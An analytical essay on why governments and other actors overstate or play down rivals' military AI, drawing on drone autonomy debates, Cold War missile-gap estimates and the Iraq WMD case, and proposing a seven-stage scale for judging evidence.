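# Why Governments Exaggerate or Play Down Rivals' Military AI

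## What is military AI, and why is a rival's so hard to measure?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to choosing targets and steering weapons. Governments, arms makers and the defence press often make claims about how much of it a rival has and how well it works, and some of these overstate the rival's capability while others understate it. The United States, China, Russia and Turkey have each made such claims or had others make them about their weapons, and the people who hear them can rarely check. Part of the difficulty is secrecy, as with any weapon, and the rest is that the capability is in software.

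### The terms

Much military AI is not a weapon. The Maven Smart System, for example, is software that US forces use for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal procurement programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines them almost identically. Its definition includes weapons that can strike without an operator even if an operator can override them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). (In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.) The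 Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

An autonomous weapon need not contain much AI. The Harpy, for example, homes in on radar signals, which takes no machine learning. Israel has sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). Yet Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found no direct evidence that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had formally fielded an "AI weapon", which the PLA's own dictionary defines as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets. Whether China had autonomous weapons in 2020 depends on which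 definition a speaker uses, and speakers seldom say which.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. A person or software may steer it. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, an operator flew the drone and picked the target. The guidance system then took over for the final dive and kept tracking the target even if the radio link failed. The Harpy, another loitering munition, attacks radars without an operator picking each one.

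A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine in October 2025, by Bondar and Mande's count, but that number is not evidence that the drones coordinated. The American company Anduril describes its Altius drones, which its Lattice software links together, as teams commanded by a single operator. Outsiders find this kind of claim the hardest to test.

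Governments debate these weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which 128 states restrict arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Their Group of Governmental Experts drafts text by consensus, so any state can block it, as a former US delegate explained in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*.

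The group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of the target. The group's chair told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group had adopted its final report, which includes a characterization of such weapons, on 4 September 2026.

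### Why software is harder to count than missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts. Two drones with the same camera, processor and warhead can differ only in their AI model, and a model's code and weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) give off no comparable signal.

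Kania wrote that nobody can readily judge a system's autonomy "by appearance alone". In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Stokes (2024) made the same point about China's large drone fleet, saying that the lack of a crew on board indicates little about how far a drone can act by itself. AI for planning, logistics or sorting intelligence is even harder to see, because there is no vehicle or launcher for a satellite to photograph.

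Even full knowledge of a drone's software would not show whether a human will control it, since the same drone can fly under human or autonomous control. The Turkish Kargu-2 has both modes, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. In such a case, a rule keeps the drone from attacking on its own, and a commander can change that rule quickly without altering anything an outsider could see.

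Updates can quickly make an assessment out of date. Kania noted that Chinese engineers could modify some remotely piloted aircraft to fly with more autonomy. If the change is only in software, it can reach a whole fleet overnight. An earlier assessment may then understate what the aircraft can do, or overstate it if the update broke something. Behaviour can also change between updates. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists shifts in response to new inputs among the features that make AI in weapons hard to govern.

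Arms makers and armies also release footage of drones finding and hitting targets. The footage may be genuine, but the maker chose the weather, the target and the take, and usually nobody was jamming the radio. Jamming is decisive in Ukraine, where most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator. Bondar and Mande describe drones drifting off course or falling out of the sky when the enemy cuts that link. Viewers of a film shot without jamming cannot tell whether a drone flies on its own software or relies on a link that an enemy would quickly cut.

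Governments also have trouble measuring their own military AI. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that the usual benchmarks come from commercial work such as software engineering, and that scores on them do not translate easily into military results. A group working with the military and industry wrote in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, that building AI robust enough for operations is much harder than the marketing suggests. A general who overrates his own system may therefore be sincere. He may also overrate a rival's if he assumes the rival has solved problems that his own engineers have not.

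Thin evidence justifies a wide range of estimates, because a rival could be stronger or weaker than the evidence suggests. It is not a reason to assume that the rival is weak. Kania judged that the PLA's capabilities "very likely extend well beyond" what open sources reveal.

### Seven stages of evidence

A weapon can exist as anything from a paragraph in a strategy document to a machine that kills people. The first question to ask about a claim is therefore which of seven stages in that range its evidence supports.

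| Stage | Proof it needs | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan or doctrine | An authentic strategy, speech or manual | Whether anyone has paid for the thing, let alone built it |
| 2. Purchase request | A tender, contract or budget line | Whether the supplier can deliver |
| 3. Prototype on show | The object at an arms fair, or a film of it working | How it performs in conditions its maker did not choose |
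| 4. Documented test | A record of the conditions, the number of attempts and the failures, with jamming and decoys | Whether a factory can produce it and troops can use it |
| 5. Delivery to units | Delivery records, or images that tie the system to a particular unit | Whether the unit trains with it, and in which mode |
| 6. Use in combat | Wreckage, or footage with a known date and place, from more than one source | Who or what chose the target |
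| 7. Use in combat with the autonomous mode switched on | Logs or settings from a recovered weapon, or credible testimony from its operators | How often it chose the right target |

The stages rank the strength of the evidence about a weapon, which may not match how far the weapon has developed. A secret programme may have armed whole brigades while outsiders have only a speech to go on, and a system with many documented contracts may never fly.

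Evidence of one stage is little help in judging the next. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 PLA equipment contracts and found AI spending in seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and automated target recognition. The contracts are solid proof of stage two, but Stokes, who cites the study, found that public information about the PLA fielding particular AI systems was still sparse in early 2024.

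Most publicity about military AI shows a prototype but doesn't document a test. Pentagon policy, for example, requires that a weapon work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Few governments publish such test results for their own weapons, and none can run the test on a rival's weapon without capturing one.

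The last step, in which a weapon picks its own target, is the hardest to prove. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. The drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal, pick out targets by computer vision and detonate on impact, but operators chose the final targets on their screens. An investigator who examined a wreck from the raid would find the cameras and processor that an autonomous weapon needs. Even with proof that jamming had cut the link, the investigator would still not know whether the drone had picked its target or kept following one that a person had picked. Finding out would require the drone's settings, its logs or an account from its operators.

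Shortening a claim often moves it to a later stage. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thought he was probably referring to the company Ziyan. Two years later the Congressional Research Service wrote that Ziyan had advertised a fully autonomous helicopter drone, the Blowfish A3, and had reportedly exported it to the Middle East. Both statements are careful, but a headline that drops "advertised" and "reportedly" could say that China has exported killer robots. An advertisement, which belongs with prototypes at stage three, would then be taken as proof of delivery at stage five, and many readers would imagine stage seven. The sale may well have happened, but the headline would give no evidence that the drones could do what the advertisement promised.

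### Lies, selections, errors and warnings

Claims that go beyond their evidence probably mislead much more often by leaving out facts than by stating something the speaker knows is false, though critics tend to call them lies. For example, a company that flies a drone twenty times and releases only the film of its one hit can mislead viewers without saying anything untrue. Contractors have a standing reason to do this because, according to Just Security, they often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

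An honest mistake is one made without intent to mislead. For example, an analyst may see a truck with no driver and call it "autonomous," or see a person at a screen and conclude that the weapon cannot work without that person.

A justified worst-case warning is different again, because it can turn out wrong without having been a mistake. Stokes warned that China's secrecy about military AI could someday lead to strategic surprise for the United States. He presented this as a possibility, gave his reason, and wrote in the same testimony that none of the PLA's lethal weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. A listener could see both how little evidence had emerged and why the lack of it was worrying. Planners need such warnings because an army that waits for proof at stage seven gets it only when the weapon is used against it.

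A warning about what a rival could do sometimes becomes a claim about what it already does, even within a single text. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. Later, while urging the Pentagon to begin experimenting, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". They may have two thresholds in mind, and nothing suggests bad faith. But a reader who sees only the second statement takes away a stage-seven claim that the first does not support.

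Statements that make a rival or one's own side look weaker fall into the same categories. A government may deny a capability it has. It may say truthfully that a human approves every strike, but omit that the software could operate without that approval. An analyst can reasonably decline to credit a rival with a weapon until there is proof, but it is an error to report the lack of proof as a finding that the weapon does not exist.

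Outsiders seldom learn what a speaker knew when making a claim. Without an internal document or a later admission, they can usually establish at most that the claim went two or three stages past its evidence. The speaker's interest in a claim doesn't prove that it is exaggerated either. A company that sells defences against drones profits from alarm about drones, but the alarm may still be justified.

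### Claims about oneself

Governments also make claims about their own military AI, based on different evidence from their claims about rivals. An army can inspect its own test records, however imperfect, but it has to infer what a rival's systems can do. The incentives also differ, since the same ministry may want to look strong to an enemy and short of money to its parliament.

Steckler (2026) gives some American examples. President Trump's AI Action Plan says US forces must adopt AI aggressively to keep their global military pre-eminence, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. These are plans, at stage one. Figures from operations need as much care, although they sound firmer. Pentagon data put one 38-day campaign at 13,000 strikes, about 340 a day, while Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven software, cites a targeting rate of 5,000 in a single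 day, according to War on the Rocks. The first figure counts strikes carried out and the second counts targets processed, and neither shows how many of the targets were correct.

The two kinds of claim reinforce each other. Kania found that Chinese military strategists study American strategy and capabilities closely to form their own assessments, and China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap. A boast that an American official meant for Congress thus reaches Beijing as information about the enemy, and China may respond with a plan to catch up. American officials then cite the plan as evidence of Chinese ambition, which it is, though it may also be partly a response to their own side's claims. Kania also cautioned that, with so little technical information available, the PLA's disclosures may include deliberate misdirection. Chinese analysts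 have good reason to suspect the same of the Pentagon.

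## What is threat inflation, and what do past cases show?

Claims about rivals' weapons misled people long before military AI existed, and historians can now compare some of the older claims with the forces the rivals really had. In several well-known cases, American officials made a rival look much stronger than it was, and in other cases that get less attention, they made it look weaker.

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". The standard is what an analyst with the same information and nothing to gain would conclude. No such analyst exists, so people who agree about what a president said can still disagree about whether he inflated the threat.

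Scholars also disagree on whether threat inflation requires the speaker to know that the threat is exaggerated. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and uses "threat emphasis" for a sincere appeal to fear. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. He gives the example of someone who warns skiers on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling them about skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may be true, but they mislead the skiers about their own risk. Friedman's broader definition suits military AI better, because outsiders seldom learn what a speaker believed. Playing down a rival's capability means describing it as smaller, later or less reliable than the evidence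 supports.

### Four explanations

Thrall and Cramer describe threat inflation as a chain of events in which leaders perceive a threat, decide how to present it, spread their account through the news media, and then succeed or fail in persuading the public. Scholars have offered four kinds of explanation, which mostly differ over where in this chain the exaggeration starts.

Realists, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states with no government above them, start with how leaders perceive threats. Leaders cannot know a rival's intentions, and guessing wrong could be fatal, so they plan for the worst case and may also present it to the public. On this view, much of what critics call inflation is a disagreement about probabilities that can be settled only in hindsight.

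Psychologists also start with perception, but they argue that leaders misread evidence in predictable ways. People tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. A government can therefore see its own arms purchases as a response to danger and a rival's as proof of hostility. People also fit new facts to what they already believe. American officials knew that Saddam Hussein had once sought nuclear weapons, so they may have assumed that he was obstructing inspectors to hide some.

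Explanations based on domestic politics focus on a later stage, when leaders decide what to tell the public. Politicians, armed services and companies can gain votes, budgets or contracts when a rival seems frightening. Whether they succeed depends on the balance of power between president and Congress, on lobbies and on the press.

Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, start with a nation's identity and values. These influence which foreign powers its leaders see as threats and which warnings its public finds natural.

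Most scholars accept that several causes of threat inflation work together, but it matters which one they emphasize because different causes need different remedies. A government that accepts the realist account would buy better satellites, but these would not help if its ministers were ignoring the photographs.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to build several hundred heavy bombers within a few years and overtake the United States. By most accounts, the Soviet air force flew the same few bombers past foreign guests more than once at a Moscow air show in 1955. The predicted "bomber gap" never opened, and by early 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have only about 135 heavy bombers that summer.

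According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), forecasters who had overestimated Soviet bomber production presumed that Moscow had cut back on bombers to build missiles. The error did not make them more cautious about Soviet industry. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes a habit of resolving uncertainties about the Soviet Union by analogy with the United States. For example, predictions that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles a year were based on what the American economy could do.

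In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American estimators judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They later lowered their forecasts, but these were still far too high. The table shows how many Soviet ICBMs they expected to be on launchers. Its figures come from an early 1960 estimate in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a memorandum titled *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

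| Date of estimate | Who made it | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | Majority of agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Early 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| Later in 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Later in 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Later in 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Majority of agencies | 10–25 (strength in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

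The analysts had good evidence about the missile because they could monitor its test flights. They had almost none about factories or launch sites, so they reasoned from what Soviet planners might want. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme needed to build that force, and instead estimated a smaller one that would still serve for deterrence or a first strike. On the seven-stage scale of evidence, they had documented tests (stage four) but only inferred large-scale delivery to units (stage five).

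The CIA's analysts knew how weak the inference was. Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's estimating office, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing of February 1961, which the CIA history preserves. He wrote that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt that the weapon was too important to leave them out. They also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was none. That reasoning was sound, but it gave them no basis for lowering their estimates.

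In 1961 photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, let analysts search much of the territory where Soviet missiles were likely to be. By September U.S. intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. A later estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, was that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on four launchers at one site. The missile flew well but was too cumbersome to deploy in quantity, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to wait for a better one.

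The Air Force and John F. Kennedy both gained from the error. The Air Force operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, and could cite a large Soviet force as a reason to build more of both. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, complained that the country was "losing the satellite missile race", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that he consistently misdescribed the trend. After he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the gap a myth on a secret White House tape.

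*Of myths and missiles*, by the historian Dwayne Day, rejects the story that Kennedy was told nothing about the missile gap until he became president. Critics sometimes say that he knew there was no gap because the government had briefed him as a candidate, but a briefing in 1960 could hardly have told him that, since the CIA itself still expected about 150 Soviet launchers by the following summer. The Eisenhower administration's spokesmen generally conceded a gap in missiles but denied that a Soviet strike could destroy America's power to retaliate (Licklider 1970, *The Missile Gap Controversy*).

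The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the Americans to believe he had a large missile force. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he made the same case to American officials in private. The CIA history lists his statements among the influences on the estimators, who had no inventory to check them against. The Soviet Union thus gained a reputation for having a large intercontinental force without paying for one. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, concluded that Khrushchev had deliberately and successfully misled the world.

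### Forecasts that were too low

The same forecasters underestimated how many missiles threatened Europe. In early 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have about 250 medium-range launchers in mid-1961 and no more than that through mid-1964. By September 1961 they expected 350 to 450 by 1962 or 1963. Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, calculated that this underestimate roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs. He blamed the Americans' ethnocentric assumption that Moscow would give priority to weapons that could reach America.

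He then tested the common belief that Washington always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards, and compared each with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the date it covered. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The midpoint exceeded the actual number only twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times. For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged about two-thirds of the actual number. Many of the launchers counted already existed or were under construction when the secretary spoke. Excluding those, the actual increase averaged three times the forecast.

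Wohlstetter's explanation concerns the opposite error to the missile gap, American underestimates of Soviet missile numbers. In his account, many American strategists thought that about 200 missiles, enough to destroy the main cities of a large country, were all either side needed, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In April 1965 McNamara said there was no indication that Moscow sought a force as large as America's. By the Pentagon's count, Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967. Embarrassment over the missile gap had probably also made officials wary of high estimates.

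The finding has limits. Wohlstetter's series begins after the missile gap, so it leaves out the worst overestimates. Many of the 51 forecasts covered the same weapons in overlapping years, so they amount to far fewer than 51 independent tests. He also counted only bombers and offensive missiles. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that government experts had usually overestimated the Soviet danger, and its main example was a false alarm about a vast Soviet missile defense system. Wohlstetter and the essay can both be right, because analysts may overestimate one kind of weapon while underestimating another.

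His articles fed a wider complaint that the CIA was too complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside critics led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes reassess the agency's intelligence. The panel, known as Team B, concluded that the CIA had badly underrated Soviet ambitions. In places it went well past the evidence. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that one might already be in secret use. It also predicted about twice as many Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984 as there turned out to be.

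### Iraq in 2003

The missile gap began with a real shortage of information, but before the invasion of Iraq the American government had much better evidence, at least on nuclear weapons. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, tested the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Officials said that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to import were really suited only to enriching uranium. Analysts at the CIA and the Energy and State Departments had already concluded that the evidence did not support this. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for enrichment, with a coating that suited rockets. President Bush also said that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, a story based on forged documents, one of which bore the name of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and had found no evidence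 of a revived nuclear programme by the time the war began.

Chemical and biological weapons are easier to hide. Iraq had owned them before 1991 and obstructed inspectors afterwards, and many experts thought it might still have some. Kaufmann accepts that nobody could have ruled this out before the war, but he objects that officials claimed to be certain. In March 2003 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said of the weapons, "We know where they are."

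Saddam Hussein's conduct made the claims easier to believe. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991 without inspectors present, so it could not easily prove that the weapons were gone. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which gave him a reason to deny having weapons. But he also feared Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the US response to his keeping inspectors out. Unlike Khrushchev, who had boasted of weapons he lacked, Saddam denied having weapons but behaved as if he had something to hide.

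According to the theory of the marketplace of ideas, open debate in a democracy should expose weak arguments for war, because the burden of war falls on voters. Kaufmann gives five reasons why this did not happen before the Iraq war. The administration shifted the debate from whether the United States could contain Iraq in its region to whether it could deter a direct attack on Americans. It controlled the intelligence and released the parts that helped its case. The president's word carried more authority than that of outside critics, however good their evidence. The press, independent experts and the opposition did not provide an effective check, and no member questioned the nuclear claims at the congressional hearings of 2002. The fifth reason was the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kaufmann regards the first four as built into the American system, so he expects such failures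 could happen again. Ronald Krebs disputed this account in an exchange of letters with Kaufmann, *Selling the Market Short?* (2005).

Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, doubts that the administration's campaign for war in Iraq persuaded many people. He argues that the public ignores most of the threats leaders warn about, as Americans ignored warnings about genetically modified food. In early 2001, before anyone was campaigning for war, 55 percent of Americans favoured invading Iraq with ground troops. Support jumped to nearly 75 percent after the September attacks and fell back within months. During the campaign it stayed within four points of 55, apart from brief rises after a speech by the secretary of state and as the war began.

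Kaufmann read similar polls and saw support climb from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003. He and Mueller differ partly because Mueller sets aside the last reading as the usual rally behind troops about to fight. The polls cannot show what would have happened without the campaign, and Mueller allows that it may have stopped support from falling. Even if Mueller is right, the public's fears may be misplaced. Videos of Islamic State beheading American hostages in 2014 alarmed Americans more than politicians' warnings did, and by 2016, 77 percent called the group a serious threat to their country's existence or survival.

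### Why alarm is hard to call off

Friedman thinks scholars too often blame misperception rather than dishonesty. He traces the problem to American power. The United States is so rich and safe that an ambitious foreign policy costs most citizens little in taxes or debt, and few of them have a reason to study it. The benefits go to a smaller group that cares a great deal, including the armed services, members of Congress with bases in their districts, and analysts who hope for government jobs. These people produce most of the information about threats. When a threat fades, their organizations remain and look for another that suits what they already do, and new politicians learn to talk as they do. The China scholar Michael Swaine has made a related charge against American accounts of the Chinese military.

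Friedman grants that it can be hard to tell a prudent warning from inflation. His theory also predicts that agencies will play down some threats, saying little about those that would force them to change how they work. If he is right, an air force run by pilots may be slow to publicise a rival's progress with pilotless aircraft.

Rosenberg asks what leaders gain from appeals to fear, including sincere ones. In 1947 President Truman wanted money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. A leading senator reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people", and Congress approved it. Sputnik helped Eisenhower pass a large education bill as a defence measure. A warning can also rally allies or deter an enemy. But the unity it brings may be brief, since one study found that a president's approval could rise for only a week or two. Fear of a foreign enemy can also turn people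 against their neighbours at home.

Leaders can also become trapped by their own warnings. Truman had described communism as a global threat, and his opponents used that description to demand help for the Nationalists in China's civil war. He had called such aid "pouring money down a rat hole", but in 1948 he approved it to protect his plans for Europe. Rosenberg adds that politicians usually suffer more politically for underrating a threat than for overrating it, which makes it risky to retract a warning. She gives Mitt Romney as an exception. In 2012 he called Russia America's main geopolitical foe, and this hurt him politically, partly because he seemed to be taking terrorism too lightly.

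### Judging a warning by what its author knew

Since a justified warning can turn out wrong, and an alarmist can be right by luck, the outcome is a poor test of a warning. The overrating of Russia's army before 2022, for example, needs a closer look before anyone calls it inflation. Kaufmann proposes four signs that an observer can look for at the time:

- The claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
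- The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker accepts weak evidence for the threat and demands strong evidence against it.
- The argument is circular, as when officials cited Saddam's hostility as proof that he had weapons and the weapons as proof that he was hostile.

By these standards the majority estimate of early 1960 was mostly an honest error. Its drafters gave a range, printed the dissents, warned that they would need to review the later figures, and cut the numbers when better evidence came. But they were too slow to react. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers reported that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the CIA kept its mid-1961 forecast at about 150.

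The Air Force's dissent looks more suspicious. Its intelligence chief credited the Soviet Union with a better missile, more bombers, more launchers in later years and more aggressive aims than the other agencies did. Each of these judgments supported a larger Air Force budget, but an officer who sincerely believed that Moscow wanted superiority might have made the same ones. The Army competed with the Air Force for money, so it had an interest in low numbers, and its forecasts were closer to the truth.

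Kaufmann judges that the case for war in Iraq fails all four tests. His judgment is strongest on nuclear weapons, where officials already had findings that contradicted their claims. A realist would answer that analysts can rarely know in advance which estimates are implausible. That is a fair defence of those who suspected Iraq of hiding chemical weapons, but not of those who claimed to know where the weapons were.

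Reassuring forecasts need as much scrutiny as alarming ones. The defence secretaries of the 1960s could see each year that the Soviet Union had built more than they had expected, and Wohlstetter found no sign that they learned from it. After several forecasts had been too low, another low one was harder to excuse as bad luck.

Kaufmann's first test will probably catch fewer claims about military AI, because experts can count so little. An observer can apply the other three by comparing a speaker's claims about different weapons and the evidence the speaker accepts for each.

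## Who gains by exaggerating a rival's military AI, and who by playing it down?

Almost everyone who talks publicly about a rival's military AI has something to gain by exaggerating it or playing it down, and many could gain from either. A defence minister may describe an enemy's drones as years ahead when asking parliament for money, and as crude and easy to jam when reassuring a nervous ally a month later. The table lists what each kind of speaker can gain. Knowing the motive helps a reader decide whether to check a claim for exaggeration or understatement.

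| Speaker | Possible gain from overstating | Possible gain from playing down |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Bigger defence budgets, support at home | Calm allies, proof that export controls or past spending worked |
| Armed services | New weapons, an excuse for defeats | Cover for losses, protection for tanks and aircraft that drones threaten |
| Intelligence agencies | Less risk of blame for missing a threat | Protection of secret sources |
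| Arms makers | Sales of defences against the rival's weapon | Sales of their own weapon in place of the rival's |
| AI companies | Government contracts, lighter regulation | Freedom to sell abroad, less blame for misuse |
| Campaigners for a ban | Urgency | A ban that looks cheap because no army has the weapon yet |
| Journalists | Readers | Good relations with officials who want calm |

### Governments and their agencies

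Whether a leader gains by exaggerating or playing down a rival's military AI often depends on which policy the leader is defending. A government that has restricted sales of advanced chips to a rival can say that the rival's AI is weak, which suggests that the controls work. If it says that the rival is catching up, it can ask for tighter controls, but critics will answer that the existing ones failed. The government's choice may have little to do with the rival's actual progress.

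In wartime, armed services also have to explain defeats. An army that has lost a column of tanks to drones can excuse its commanders by calling the drones unstoppable, or it can hide the losses and reassure the tank crews it sends next by saying the drones did little damage.

Intelligence agencies sometimes play down a rival because disclosing what they know would reveal how they learned it. When a Soviet fighter shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, in 1983, the Reagan administration released American intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) suggests that the administration could take this risk because the intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. If the source had been more valuable,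 the agencies might have kept quiet. An agency that obtained the logs of a rival's drone could prove that the drone had chosen its own target, but might say nothing to protect its source.

### How an honest report can run high

Agencies can also overstate a threat without lying. Suppose an analyst must give one number for a rival's stock of a certain autonomous drone. Her best guess is 100, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, so she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true number is between 70 and 130.

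If her drone estimate is too low, troops may lack defences and she may face an inquiry. If it is too high, the ministry wastes some money. Suppose that missing a drone is four times as bad as wrongly adding one.

She can start at 100 and ask whether 101 would be a better report. There is a 50 percent chance that the true number is higher, in which case the extra unit saves her a cost of 4. There is also a 50 percent chance that it isn't, in which case the extra unit adds a cost of 1. The expected saving is 2 and the expected cost is 0.5, so she should go up. At each higher number, the chance that the truth is higher still gets smaller, and she should stop when the saving equals the cost. If F is the probability that the true number is no higher than her report, she stops where

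4 × (1 − F) = 1 × F, which gives F = 4/5.

Her best report is therefore the 80th percentile of her belief, the number she thinks has an 80 percent chance of being high enough. On a bell curve this lies about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so she reports 100 + 0.84 × 30, or about 125.

That is a sensible answer if the army wants to know how many drones to prepare for. But a reader who takes it as her estimate of how many drones exist will think there are 25 more than she does. The overstatement also grows as her evidence gets worse. With a standard deviation of 10 she would report about 108, and with 60 about 150, though her central guess is 100 in every case. The rival's secrecy can thus raise the number an honest analyst reports without changing her central guess.

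The margin can also be added twice. A minister who mistakes 125 for the central guess and adds the same margin again, for the same reason, will tell parliament that the rival has 150.

The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and overestimates can instead hurt the analyst more than underestimates. If they hurt her four times as much, her best report would be the 20th percentile, about 75. American officials embarrassed by the missile gap had some reason to guess low in the 1960s, when their forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low. An agency can avoid the confusion by publishing the central guess beside the cautious one and explaining the difference.

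### Companies and campaigners

Arms makers gain when customers fear a rival's drones and think the company's product can stop them. Lange (2026), who writes about and tests defence technology, says that interceptors, which are drones built to hit other drones, bring down few or no targets at most demonstrations. He blames the difficulty of autonomy, and buyers and investors who know too little about computer vision to judge a glossy video. Lange was advertising a series of articles on the subject, so he has an interest in raising doubts, and he gives no count of demonstrations. But he points out that Ukraine employs thousands of interceptor pilots and crews, which would be strange if the software could do their work.

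Some sellers probably believe what they say. *The Drone and AI Delusion*, by the pseudonymous Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), criticises a speech in Taipei in which Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, urged Taiwanese students to help build a high-tech deterrent against China. It argues that Luckey and the investors behind defence start-ups misunderstand how armies win wars and mistake new tactics for a transformation of strategy. If that is right, they are mistaken rather than dishonest, though they still profit from the mistake.

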